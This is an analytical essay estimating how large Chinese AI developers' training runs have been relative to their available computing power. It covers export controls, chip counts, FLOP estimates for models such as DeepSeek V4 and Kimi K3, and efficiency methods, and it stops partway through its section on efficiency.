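# Will Chinese AI developers train the largest models their computing power allows?

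## What a compute ceiling is, and what it means to train below it

Large language models learn to predict text from enormous collections of it, which takes a vast amount of arithmetic on specialised chips. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai train some of the strongest of these models, while United States export controls restrict the chips they can get. People who forecast how large the biggest Chinese models will become therefore tend to start by estimating how many chips a company could gather and how long it could run them. This gives a maximum, but it doesn't show whether a company would want to use that much computing power on a single model.

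### Training runs and their size

A training run is one continuous process of fitting a model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, to data. The data comes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pre-training, usually the most expensive stage, the model predicts the next token across trillions of tokens, and the training software adjusts the parameters to reduce the errors. Then, in post-training, developers fine-tune the model on selected examples and apply reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a task, a program scores them, and the software adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

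DeepSeek's report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a typical training sequence. The company pre-trained its larger model on 33 trillion tokens. It then used fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to build separate specialist models for fields such as mathematics and coding. Finally, it combined their skills in one model by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

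That model has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion of them for each token. It is a mixture of experts, a design in which each token passes through only a few of the model's many sub-networks. The parameters used for a token are called active parameters, and the compute needed for training depends mostly on how many there are.

The unit of cost is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on real numbers. As a token moves forward through the model, each active parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, so 2 FLOP. Working backwards to find how each parameter should change costs about twice that, another 4. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains this derivation (Epoch AI is a research institute that keeps public databases on AI computing), and the usual rule follows from it:

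training FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

For DeepSeek's model, that is 6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion, or about 10²⁵ FLOP. Training on the same data with all 1.6 trillion parameters active would have taken over thirty times as much compute. The largest run Epoch AI knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, took roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

The rule gives only a rough estimate, because it ignores some of the work inside the model and all the communication between chips. The analyst Ryan Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, applies it to several Chinese models and treats the results as good to an order of magnitude for this reason. The rule also misses post-training. Reinforcement learning spends most of its time generating attempts, and a generated token needs only the forward pass, so a developer could put a great deal of computing into that stage without changing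 the estimate.

### From chips to a ceiling

The size of a run can also be worked out from the hardware:

training FLOP = chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of the chips' theoretical speed that the run achieves. Chips lose some of that speed while they wait for data from memory and from one another. Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives 30 to 50 per cent as typical for large runs. For Huawei's Ascend chips, Cunningham assumes 30 per cent, based on a result Huawei reported for a well-tuned run. To allow for failures and restarts, he separately assumes that only 40 to 75 per cent of the elapsed time moves training forward.

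A developer's compute ceiling is the largest training run it could carry out if it used all the chips it can access for as long as is practical. For example, a hypothetical developer might have 50,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and run them at 40 per cent utilisation for ten million seconds, a little under four months. That run would use 50,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 10⁷, or 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If four months were the longest practical run, this would be the developer's compute ceiling.

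Some developers do plan this way. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that a Korean team built for its government's "sovereign AI" project. The team had 512 Nvidia B200 chips for about 70 days, treated the resulting FLOP as a fixed budget, and chose a design to fit it. The team therefore trained at or very near its compute ceiling, although a timetable set the 70 days and a longer one would have raised the ceiling.

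Nothing physical stops a company from running one training job for years, but Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022) argue in *The longest training run* that beyond some length it would do better to start later. A developer that wants the best possible model by some date can start now, or start later with better chips and methods but less time. Suppose the useful computing that a given budget buys grows at a continuous yearly rate g. A run that starts at time S and ends at time T then yields an amount proportional to e^(gS) × (T − S). For a fixed end date, that product is largest when T − S = 1/g, so the best run is shorter when progress is faster. A run longer than 1/g yields less than a run of length 1/g that starts later and ends on the same date.

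The limit on a training run's length depends on g. Sevilla and colleagues estimate g at 0.28 when only hardware improves, which gives a limit of about three and a half years. Including their estimate for better algorithms shortens it to 1.2 years. Epoch AI has since repeated the calculation with algorithms improving threefold a year and hardware 1.35-fold. Those are continuous rates of about 1.10 and 0.30, which add up to 1.40, so the limit is 1/1.40 of a year, or 8.6 months, with an uncertainty range of 6.1 to 14.2 months. This is the source of the common figure of about nine months. Epoch expects the leading developers' runs, which have been lengthening by a factor of about 1.4 a year, to reach the limit around 2027.

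Nine months is a soft limit, and some of the assumptions behind it fit China badly. A developer that rents its chips has a reason to wait and then rent many for a short time, a case that Sevilla and colleagues mention but do not work through. A developer under export controls may not get better chips by waiting. But removing hardware progress from the calculation entirely raises the best training length only to about eleven months. For the hypothetical developer, training for nine months instead of four would raise the ceiling from 2 × 10²⁶ to about 4.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

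### Three ceilings that are easy to confuse

People most often quote the number of chips in the whole country. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that about 10 per cent of the AI computing power added worldwide since 2022 has ended up in China, including chips that China makes itself, and 72 per cent in the United States. Analysts usually count in H100-equivalents, which ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* calculates by dividing a chip's peak speed at 8-bit precision by that of Nvidia's H100. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total, which would put that total near two million. The smuggling estimate alone ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

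The Institute for Progress, a Washington think-tank, estimates that with no exports and no smuggling the United States would hold 21 to 49 times as much of the AI computing power produced in 2026 as China. It infers that the United States would have a much greater capacity to train frontier models, the most capable in the world at a given date. That seems right as a comparison of countries, but it does not give the size of any developer's training run, because no company controls all of a country's chips. Epoch AI notes that even worldwide, a lot of AI computing power goes to organisations other than the top developers.

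A single developer has access to much less computing power than China as a whole, though some of it can come from chips outside the country. Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* cites an estimate that remote access supplies nearly a quarter of the computing power available to China. It adds that Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are believed to hold large stockpiles of Nvidia chips, while the outlook for DeepSeek, Moonshot and other smaller companies is much worse. A developer's ceiling can drop quickly. For example, a US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for Chinese companies' access to large amounts of advanced computing power in overseas data centres.

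The set of chips that a developer can join into one training job is smaller still. The chips in a run exchange updates continuously, so one slow or incompatible machine holds up the others. Cunningham points out that China's chipmakers use different software, communication systems and number formats, and that there is little public evidence of anyone training a single model across several makers' chips. Chips at different sites are also harder to combine, although developers can do it with enough engineering. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia at about 81,000 H100-equivalents, or about 4 per cent of a national stock of two million.

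Counting in H100-equivalents also overstates the value of Chinese chips for training. Cunningham estimates that Nvidia's GB300 has three to five times the raw computing power of a recent Ascend chip but delivers eight to ten times as much in frontier training. A count based on peak speed could therefore overstate Ascend chips' contribution to a training run by a factor of about two. Chips that cannot be used in the main run are still useful for experiments, fine-tuning and serving (running finished models for users).

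A developer's compute ceiling, then, counts the chips within its own reach, less any that it cannot join to the job.

### The run-to-ceiling ratio

The run-to-ceiling ratio is the FLOP of a developer's largest actual run divided by its compute ceiling at the time. If the invented developer's largest run used 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, its ratio against the four-month ceiling would be 0.25. A forecaster who knew the ratio could multiply it by a projected ceiling to project the size of the largest run.

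The ratio falls if the ceiling covers a longer period, even if the developer does nothing differently. Against a nine-month ceiling, the same run has a ratio of about 0.11. Low ratios are also probably normal everywhere, so a Chinese ratio of 0.2 would not by itself be a sign of unusual restraint. Developers also need research compute for experiments, synthetic data and models they never release, and Cunningham thinks the final run, which produces the released model, may take a fifth or less of a programme's total. Epoch AI found that final runs made up a small share of research compute spending at all three companies it examined.

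Estimates of this ratio are also imprecise. Epoch AI's estimates of training compute may be off by up to a factor of three in either direction even when it rates them as confident, and by up to a factor of ten at the next grade down. A threefold error in the estimate for the training run means that a ratio of 0.3 could be anything from 0.1 to 0.9. Uncertainty about the developer's chips adds to this error, since outsiders usually know less about a developer's chips than about its models. A consistent pattern across several developers and years is therefore much stronger evidence than any single ratio.

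### Scarcity and choice

A training run can be small because the developer has few chips or because it prefers to use them for something else. In principle, giving the developer more chips would show which. If its largest run grew in proportion, chips were the limit. If the extra chips went to customers or experiments and the largest run barely changed, the developer was choosing to keep the run small.

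In practice the two are hard to separate, because a shortage makes saving compute more attractive. If the invented developer needs 20,000 of its 50,000 chips to serve users, it can train on the remaining 30,000, or 60 per cent. If it then loses half its chips but has the same users to serve, only 5,000 remain for training, or 20 per cent of its new total. The shortage has lowered both the ceiling and the share of it that the developer uses for training. From outside, the developer looks just like a company that has lost interest in large models.

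Something like this seems to be happening at Alibaba. In Mint's *Chinese AI developers say they can’t beat America without better chips*, Justin Lin, speaking in January 2026 as head of the company's Qwen models, said "we are stretched thin" and that meeting delivery demands took most of its resources. This seems to reflect both scarcity and choice. Alibaba could in theory turn customers away and train something larger, but it chooses not to. With three times the chips, it might not have to choose. Mint also reports that export controls have dissuaded many Chinese companies from attempting state-of-the-art AI at all, which is a choice caused by scarcity. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* similarly traces Chinese companies' emphasis on efficiency and adoption partly to necessity and partly to government policy.

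There are five main reasons to think that Chinese developers would stop short of their ceilings even with more chips:

- Efficient methods let a developer reach a given level of capability with fewer FLOP.
- A fast follower, which reaches a capability some months after the leader, can copy what the leader has shown to work and skip much of the cost of finding out.
- Revenue is thin: Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn together from AI.
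- Many Chinese developers publish open weights, meaning the model's parameters, so competitors can sell access to a model whose training they did not pay for.
- Serving and research need the same chips, and may bring a quicker return.

The opposing view is that Chinese developers already train the largest models they can. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit*, written after a tour of several of the companies, concludes that compute shortages are holding them back. It quotes an estimate that OpenAI alone has about as much computing power as the whole Chinese AI industry. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* gives more specific evidence, all from unnamed sources. Moonshot, which rents its training chips and looks abroad for them first, expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more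 if it loses all overseas computing. Z.ai is late with a model of roughly 3 trillion parameters, and the new US rule could delay it further.

That is good evidence that chips limit how often these companies release models. It is weaker evidence that chips limit model size, since a company short of chips can also wait longer and train the model it had planned. American safeguards against distillation also account for part of Z.ai's delay. In the meantime, Z.ai has released a smaller model, built on an existing one with 750 billion parameters, and says that a new design lets it match models three or four times as large. Without the leaks about the delayed larger model, Z.ai would appear to have decided that it did not need one.

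## How large Chinese training runs have been

Most leading Chinese developers release open weights, usually with a technical report, so outsiders know more about their training than about American companies' training. The rule for estimating a run's size uses the number of active parameters and the number of training tokens. At least one of these figures is missing for several of the biggest models of 2026, so any estimate for those models has to assume it.

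### The largest known runs

These estimates cover pre-training only.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated FLOP | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 685 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | Disclosed figures |
| Kimi K2 (July 2025) | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | Disclosed figures |
| Kimi K2.5 (early 2026) | 1 trillion | 32 billion | K2's, plus about 15 trillion | 5.9 × 10²⁴ in all | Disclosed figures |
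| GLM-5.1 (2026) | 754 billion | 37 billion assumed | 33 trillion assumed | 7 × 10²⁴ | Total disclosed, the rest assumed |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (2026) | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | Disclosed figures |
| Qwen3.8-Max (July 2026) | 2.4 trillion | Unknown; 74 to 90 billion assumed | Unknown; 30 trillion assumed | 1.3 to 1.6 × 10²⁵ | Total disclosed, the rest assumed |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | Unknown; 30 trillion assumed | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | Parameters disclosed, tokens assumed |
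| Largest Doubao model | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | None |

The estimates for DeepSeek's models and Moonshot's K2 are the firmest. Moonshot's technical report *Kimi K2* (2025) gives both figures the rule needs. For V4 Pro, DeepSeek's report gives 33 trillion tokens and its model card gives "more than 32T", a difference too small to matter here. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) provides an outside check on V3. It puts DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that DeepSeek made from V3 largely by reinforcement learning, at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This is a fifth more than the rule gives for V3 alone, and some of the difference is presumably the extra training.

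The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) says that Moonshot made Kimi K2.5 by training the existing K2 on about 15 trillion more tokens of text and images. Strictly, that makes two runs of about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP each. Because a developer can train a model in stages like this, its largest single run may understate the total computing used to train the finished model.

The estimate for Z.ai's GLM-5.1 is only illustrative. It assumes the same token count as V4 Pro and the same number of active parameters as V3, which is similar in total size. Qwen3.8-Max, Alibaba's largest model with a known size, has 2.4 trillion parameters. Its assumed range of active parameters comes from applying the active shares of V4 Pro and Kimi K3 (about 3.1 and 3.7 per cent) to that total.

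ByteDance's Doubao is the most serious gap in the evidence, since ByteDance may well have done larger training runs than anyone else in China. Epoch AI notes that the best Chinese models are not always the ones that used the most training compute, and guesses that Doubao Pro was inefficient for its size. If so, the largest Chinese run at a given time may have produced a model that few people abroad noticed.

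### The jump in model size in 2026

Until early 2026, the largest open Chinese models had about a trillion parameters. When DeepSeek released V4 Pro, The Decoder described it as the largest open-weight model available, well above Kimi K2.6 at 1.1 trillion. Two much larger models followed in July. Moonshot AI announced a 2.8-trillion-parameter model in *Kimi K3* (2026), which said that Kimi models had been the largest open ones for nine of the previous twelve months. Days later, Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8-Max, which has 2.4 trillion parameters.

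Total parameters mostly determine how much memory a model needs. Wallstreetcn's *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练* (roughly, "Understanding Kimi K3's pre-training") gives the calculation for K3. At two bytes per parameter, one copy of the model takes about 5.6 terabytes, which would fit on about seventy chips with 80 gigabytes each. Training must also store the direction in which each parameter should change and various intermediate results, which brings the total to tens of terabytes. A cluster of a thousand or more chips can easily hold that much. The harder problem is keeping all the chips busy while they pass data to one another.

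A model with more parameters can take less computing to train. Kimi K2 has nearly 50% more parameters than DeepSeek-V3, but its training took slightly less computing because fewer of its parameters are active for each token.

K3, by contrast, did bring a large increase in computing. Moonshot doubled the number of sub-networks that each token passes through, from 8 to 16, and deepened the model from 61 layers to 93. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card lists 104 billion active parameters, 3.25 times as many as K2. Even if Moonshot used no more tokens than it had for K2, K3's run was more than three times as large. (Moonshot also claims that K3 gets about 2.5 times as much out of its computing as K2, but this doesn't change the FLOP count.)

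*Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, a newsletter article, contrasts DeepSeek's and Moonshot's own accounts of their designs. DeepSeek redesigned V4 largely to process long inputs more efficiently. Moonshot argued that open models had been stuck at around a trillion parameters while developers put their effort into reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, and that pre-training now had to catch up. Moonshot's K3 has more than twice as many active parameters as DeepSeek's V4 Pro, so the companies made quite different decisions about how much computation to use on each token, even though both complain of having too few Nvidia chips.

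### American runs and the growth rates

Grok 4 is still the largest American run with a public estimate. It took roughly 50 times as much computing as V4 Pro, or 27 times as much as K3 if K3 used 30 trillion tokens. This comparison may make the American side look further ahead than it is, since Epoch AI thinks Grok 4 and its predecessor were also inefficient for their size. A closer comparison is between R1 and OpenAI's o1, the reasoning model it followed. Epoch guesses that o1 took 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times its figure for R1, but calls the guess speculative.

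No public estimate exists of the training compute used for the closed American models of 2026, such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the two that Moonshot says still beat K3 overall. A table of leading American and Chinese models from Epoch AI also has no training compute figure for GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. Other models may therefore have overtaken Grok 4 in training compute long ago, and comparing it with K3 sets an American model from 2025 against a Chinese one from 2026.

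Growth rates show the trend better, but the detailed ones are old. Epoch AI took the ten largest models at each date, separately for China and the rest of the world, and kept only the language models, which left 49 Chinese models and 60 others. From late 2021, training compute grew 2.9-fold a year for the Chinese models and 4.8-fold for the others. Counting only the largest model at each date, the rates were 3.1-fold and 4.2-fold. The data end on 7 January 2025, just before R1 was released, and the non-Chinese figures cover Europe and other regions as well as the United States. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of the world's frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 per cent interval of four to six.

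In the same analysis, Epoch AI estimated that Chinese runs, growing 2.9-fold a year, would need about two years to reach the level of the non-Chinese trend at the time. This implies that Chinese runs were then roughly an eighth as large, since 2.9² is about 8.4. A slightly different statistical fit gives 3.5-fold annual growth and a lag of a year and a half, which implies a gap of about 6.5 times. By April 2026, Epoch AI judged that the gap in training compute had grown since then, "though not dramatically so".

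The newer models fit the older trend fairly well. The increase from R1's 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in January 2025 to K3's 1.9 × 10²⁵ in July 2026 implies growth of about 2.8-fold a year. But the match depends heavily on K3's token count, which is unknown. The rate would be 1.8-fold with 15.5 trillion tokens and 3.9-fold with 50 trillion. If ByteDance had already trained a model much larger than R1 by January 2025, the true rate is lower whatever K3's token count.

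The slowdown in Chinese growth doesn't quite match the timing of American export controls. Epoch's best fit puts the start of the slowdown in October 2021, a year before the United States first restricted exports of advanced AI chips. Before then, Chinese developers had been catching up from a low base, a pace that couldn't last indefinitely. Most of the slower period does fall under the controls, and one fitted line cannot separate their effect from that of smaller budgets or different priorities.

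### Kimi K3 against its ceiling

K3 is the only very large Chinese model with a reported chip count. In July 2026 Bloomberg reported that Moonshot had trained it on a cluster of about 20,000 Nvidia chips supplied by Alibaba, one of Moonshot's main investors. According to The Next Web's account of the report, these chips make up a substantial portion of Moonshot's computing power. Bloomberg's unnamed sources said the chips were H200s, the most capable of Nvidia's Hopper generation. Alibaba denied supplying H200s but did not deny the deal.

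An H200 has a peak speed of about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second in the 16-bit format commonly used for training. For a run of 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, at 30 per cent utilisation, the ceiling is:

20,000 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.3 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 4.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Training K3 takes about 6 × 104 billion, or 6.2 × 10¹¹, FLOP per token. A run at the ceiling would therefore have covered about 74 trillion tokens.

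Moonshot has not disclosed how many tokens it trained K3 on, how many chips it used or how long they ran, according to Wallstreetcn. Thirty trillion tokens seems a reasonable assumption, because DeepSeek used 33 trillion for V4 Pro and Moonshot had trained the K2 series on about 30.5 trillion by the time of K2.5. On that assumption, K3's run took about 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 41 per cent of the ceiling. The whole cluster could have done it in 37 days, and about 8,100 of its chips in 90 days.

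This ratio moves a lot when the assumptions change:

| Assumption changed | Ceiling (FLOP) | K3's run (FLOP) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.6 × 10²⁵ | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | 0.41 |
| 15.5 trillion tokens, as for K2 | 4.6 × 10²⁵ | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | 0.21 |
| 50 trillion tokens | 4.6 × 10²⁵ | 3.1 × 10²⁵ | 0.68 |
| 40 per cent utilisation | 6.2 × 10²⁵ | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | 0.30 |
| A quarter of the time lost to failures | 3.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | 0.54 |
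| Nine months instead of 90 days | 1.4 × 10²⁶ | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | 0.14 |
| Other chips double the capacity | 9.2 × 10²⁵ | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | 0.20 |
| The chips are H20s | 0.7 × 10²⁵ | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | 2.7 |

The bottom row is impossible as it stands, because no run can exceed its ceiling, but the type of chip is uncertain. Tom's Hardware's *China's 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 beats Claude Fable 5 in Frontend Code Arena* notes that Moonshot's own disclosures point to export-grade Nvidia chips and another, unnamed supplier. Moonshot says in its announcement that it ran some of K3's tests on H20s, which are Hopper chips that Nvidia slowed down for the Chinese market to about 15 per cent of the H200's peak speed. Yet 20,000 H20s could not have trained K3 in 90 days, even on K2's 15.5 trillion tokens. Either the cluster consists mainly of faster chips, or the run took much longer, or Moonshot did a good part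 of the work elsewhere. Another candidate is the H800, an earlier export version with slower links between chips but the same 16-bit speed as the H100, so the ceiling would stay about the same. South China Morning Post's *China's Moonshot claims to build models with fewer high-end AI chips* reports that, according to a Moonshot executive, the company trained Kimi K2 Thinking on H800s.

Some evidence also suggests that 20,000 chips is too low. The American government says that Moonshot bought systems with Blackwell chips, the generation after Hopper, and rented time on foreign clouds, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*. A person familiar with Moonshot told Bloomberg that the company can access Blackwell chips through South-East Asia. Nobody has published a number, so the doubled capacity in the table is only an illustration.

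The only Blackwell deal of known size is small. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) covers a Bloomberg report that Moonshot signed a contract for 32 servers, and adds that Moonshot disputes the documents. At the usual eight chips per server, that is 256 chips. They are faster than Hoppers but would raise the ceiling by only a few per cent.

Moonshot may also have used a smaller cluster. Wallstreetcn guesses that the company has resources similar to DeepSeek's and can gather thousands of Hopper-class chips. If Moonshot had trained K3 on 5,000 of them, the assumed 30 trillion tokens would have taken almost five months. A run that long is quite possible, and the ratio over that period would be close to one.

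The rule leaves out 8-bit training and post-training, both of which affect the run itself. Training in an 8-bit format doubles a Hopper chip's peak speed, which would raise the ceiling if utilisation did not fall much. Post-training was unusually heavy for K3. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* describes nine specialist models, which Moonshot distilled into one, and 51.2 million simulated computer environments for reinforcement learning and testing. If this work used half as much compute as pre-training, the base ratio would rise from 0.41 to 0.61.

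Most of the uncertainty comes from the token count and the length of the run. Moonshot could settle the token count by publishing it. The run length is partly a matter of convention, and a forecaster who projects nine-month ceilings should use 0.14 for K3 rather than 0.41.

### Alibaba and ByteDance

A low ratio would be stronger evidence that a company chose to train a smaller model than it could if the company had plenty of chips. Alibaba is the obvious candidate, since it could lease 20,000 chips to another developer. However, its total number of chips is unknown, as is most of the information needed to estimate the size of Qwen3.8-Max.

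In Asianet Newsable's *BABA Stock At Near Two-Month Highs*, which also relays Bloomberg, people familiar with discussions inside Alibaba say some staff were disappointed that Moonshot's Kimi had outperformed Qwen, because the two teams had comparable training resources. If the resources were equal, the Qwen team had the same 90-day ceiling as Moonshot, 4.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Qwen3.8-Max, which is assumed to have taken 1.3 to 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, would then have used 0.29 to 0.35 of that ceiling.

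But this ceiling applies only to the Qwen team, and Alibaba could have given the team more chips. If it had given Qwen the chips it leased to Moonshot, the ceiling would have doubled and the ratio would have fallen to between 0.14 and 0.18. Alibaba's cloud business also has other customers. If Alibaba could gather 100,000 Hopper-class chips for one run, a number invented for illustration, the ratio would be about 0.06.

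The lease is the clearest example of a Chinese developer choosing not to use all its available computing power for its own models. Alibaba let Moonshot, a competitor, train on 20,000 chips, and Moonshot's model beat Alibaba's. Alibaba had commercial reasons for the lease. It is an investor in Moonshot, expects the companies it backs to use its cloud, and presumably earns rent. Alibaba's Qwen team may also have been unable to use the chips. Their location is unclear, and The Next Web points out that Chinese cloud companies sometimes lease capacity from foreign owners abroad and rent it to others. Even so, a company determined to train the largest model it could would surely have tried to use the chips itself.

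ByteDance's ratio can't be estimated because the size of its largest Doubao model isn't public and there is no reliable count of its chips.

### Chips or choice

Moonshot looks much more like a company short of chips than one that prefers small models. Its largest training run at least tripled in size in a year. Citing two people familiar with the matter, The Information's *Chinese AI Startup Moonshot Seeks More Nvidia Blackwell Chips for Next Model* reports that Moonshot is already discussing a significantly larger Kimi K4 and would need more advanced Nvidia chips to train it.

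This seems to conflict with a ratio of 0.41, which suggests that Moonshot could have used the chips it already had to train a model that needed more than twice as much computing power. Some of those chips were probably in use for other work. Asianet Newsable says the Alibaba cluster runs Kimi for users as well as training it, and after K3's launch Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions because it was short of computing power. If serving users took half the cluster, K3's training run would have used 81 per cent of the rest, not counting any experiments.

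DeepSeek also used some of its computing power to train a second model alongside V4 Pro. V4 Flash has 13 billion active parameters and was trained on a similar amount of data, which took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Putting that computing power into Pro instead would have made Pro's run only about 26 per cent larger, and DeepSeek evidently thought a cheap second model was worth more.

Moonshot comes closest to showing what a developer does with extra chips, but it has not said how many it had when it trained K2. K2 would have needed only about 1,300 H800s for 90 days, at the same 30 per cent utilisation. If Moonshot had 5,000 at the time, its ratio was about 0.26 and rose with K3, which would mean that it gave the main run a larger share of its computing as it gained chips. If it had 2,000, the ratio was 0.65 and fell, which would mean that other uses took most of the increase.

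The gaps in the record also bias it. Moonshot and DeepSeek publish the most about their runs, and they are smaller companies with a strong reason to get the most out of limited hardware. Alibaba and ByteDance have much larger businesses that also need their chips, and they disclose less about their biggest models. Applying K3's ratio to all the chips ByteDance owns would probably predict too large a run.

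## Whether efficient methods make training runs smaller

Chinese developers have a reputation for getting a lot out of few chips. Efficient methods can let a company train a good model with less computing power, but whether Chinese training runs will stay small depends on what the methods save and what developers do with the savings.

### What the methods save

A dense model uses all its parameters to process each token. A mixture-of-experts model has many sub-networks, called experts, and a small router that sends each token to the few experts it scores highest. DeepSeek-V3 uses 8 of its 256 experts for each token, Kimi K2 uses 8 of 384 and Kimi K3 uses 16 of 896, so the share of experts used has fallen from 3.1 per cent to 1.8 per cent. According to *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025), Moonshot found that adding experts while holding FLOP fixed consistently lowered the model's prediction error.

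A mixture-of-experts design saves less computing than the parameter counts suggest. A dense model as large as V4 Pro would have taken far more computing to train, but it would also have been better, so the fair comparison is with a smaller dense model of equal quality. Extra experts also take up memory, and the router may overload some and underuse others, which leaves chips idle. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* explains that Moonshot corrects this imbalance by calculating each expert's adjustment directly from the spread of router scores, whereas DeepSeek-V3 used small fixed steps. Moonshot's method keeps more of the chips busy, but it doesn't reduce the FLOP needed for training.

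Attention, the part of a model that relates each token to earlier ones, offers another saving. In its standard form the model compares every token with every token before it, so a text twice as long needs about four times as many comparisons. DeepSeek's V4 models compress their stored record of earlier tokens, merging several entries into one. In some layers, each token then consults only the compressed entries that look most relevant. With a million tokens of input, DeepSeek estimates in *DeepSeek-V4* that V4 Pro needs 27 per cent of the computation per token of the older V3.2, and 10 per cent of the memory for that record. (The 27 per cent counts low-precision operations as cheaper ones, so it isn't purely a fall in the number of operations.)

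Moonshot took a different approach with K3, in which three of every four attention layers keep a fixed-size memory and update it as they process the text. Their computation therefore grows in proportion to the length of the text. A fixed-size memory loses some detail, so every fourth layer still uses full attention. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* reports that an experimental model from 2025 using the same technique needed up to 75 per cent less memory and generated output up to six times as fast, again at a million tokens.

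All of these figures describe running a finished model on very long inputs. Efficient attention saves less computing in training, where texts are usually much shorter. For instance, DeepSeek trained the sparse attention in its latest small model on sequences of 64,000 tokens. The rule of 6 FLOP per active parameter per token leaves out the comparisons between tokens, so more efficient attention barely changes estimates based on that rule.

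Low-precision arithmetic leaves the number of FLOP in a training run unchanged. It represents numbers with fewer bits, which lets a chip do the same operations faster and move less data. Because 8-bit training doubles peak speed, a Hopper cluster could in principle finish a 90-day run in 45 days, or do twice as many FLOP in 90 days.

Four-bit formats have done less for training so far. DeepSeek stores V4's experts in 4 bits, but says existing chips multiply a 4-bit number by an 8-bit one no faster than they multiply two 8-bit numbers. Future chips could in theory do this mixed multiplication a third more efficiently. Moonshot says in its K3 announcement that it trained the model for 4-bit weights only from fine-tuning onward, not during pre-training, the stage the FLOP estimates cover.

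The clearest saving in training FLOP comes from a better optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters to reduce its errors. Pandaily's *Kimi Open Source Moonlight* reports that an optimiser called Muon was about twice as compute-efficient as the usual AdamW in Moonshot's tests, so a developer could reach the same quality with roughly half the FLOP. Moonshot used a version of Muon for K2, and DeepSeek adopted Muon for V4.

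Moonshot claims, from its own measurements, that K3's design, training methods and data together make it about 2.5 times as efficient as K2. Muon's factor of two is not a further gain over K2, because K2 already had it.

### What developers do with the savings

More efficient methods can make a training run smaller, leave it unchanged or make it larger, depending on what the developer is trying to do. Effective compute is training FLOP multiplied by the gain from better methods. If that gain is 2.5, a developer that only wants to match its previous model needs 40 per cent as many FLOP as before. A developer with a fixed budget uses the same number of FLOP and gets 2.5 times the effective compute. The run could even grow if the developer decides that the better return on each FLOP justifies spending more.

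K3 looks very different from the first case. K2's run took about 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so if Moonshot's claim of a 2.5-fold efficiency gain is right, it could have matched K2 with about 1.2 × 10²⁴. Instead it used 3.25 times as much computing per token as it had for K2. Even on K2's 15.5 trillion tokens, K3's run would have taken 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Effective compute would then have risen about eightfold, with a factor of 3.25 from extra FLOP and 2.5 from better methods. With 30 trillion tokens, the rise would be nearly sixteenfold. The large efficiency gain didn't make K3's run smaller, but K3 doesn't show that it made the run larger, because Moonshot may well have had more chips by then.

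Competition gives developers a reason to behave like this. Epoch AI estimates that better methods multiply effective compute threefold a year and that training compute grows fivefold, so effective compute at the frontier grows about fifteenfold a year. A Chinese developer whose methods also improve threefold would have to make its training runs five times as large each year to stay the same distance behind. Better methods let it use less compute without falling further behind only if its rivals don't have them, and these companies publish a great deal. K3, for example, uses a form of attention compression that came from DeepSeek-V2, and its expert routing builds on DeepSeek-V3's.

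With V4, DeepSeek used its efficiency savings for both a smaller training run and a larger one. V4 Flash took roughly three-quarters as much computing to train as V3, and its base version beats V3.2's on most of DeepSeek's internal benchmarks. V4 Pro took about three times as much computing as V3, so it is the relevant model for forecasting the largest run.

The best evidence for shrinking runs is DeepSeek's next small model, which the company describes in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). It has 552 billion parameters in its main network, and DeepSeek trained it on 45 trillion tokens of text and images. The model uses 8 billion active parameters per token when it reads a prompt and 16 billion when it writes. Training presumably needs all 16 billion, because the model has to predict a token at every position. The run then comes to:

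6 × 16 billion × 45 trillion ≈ 4.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

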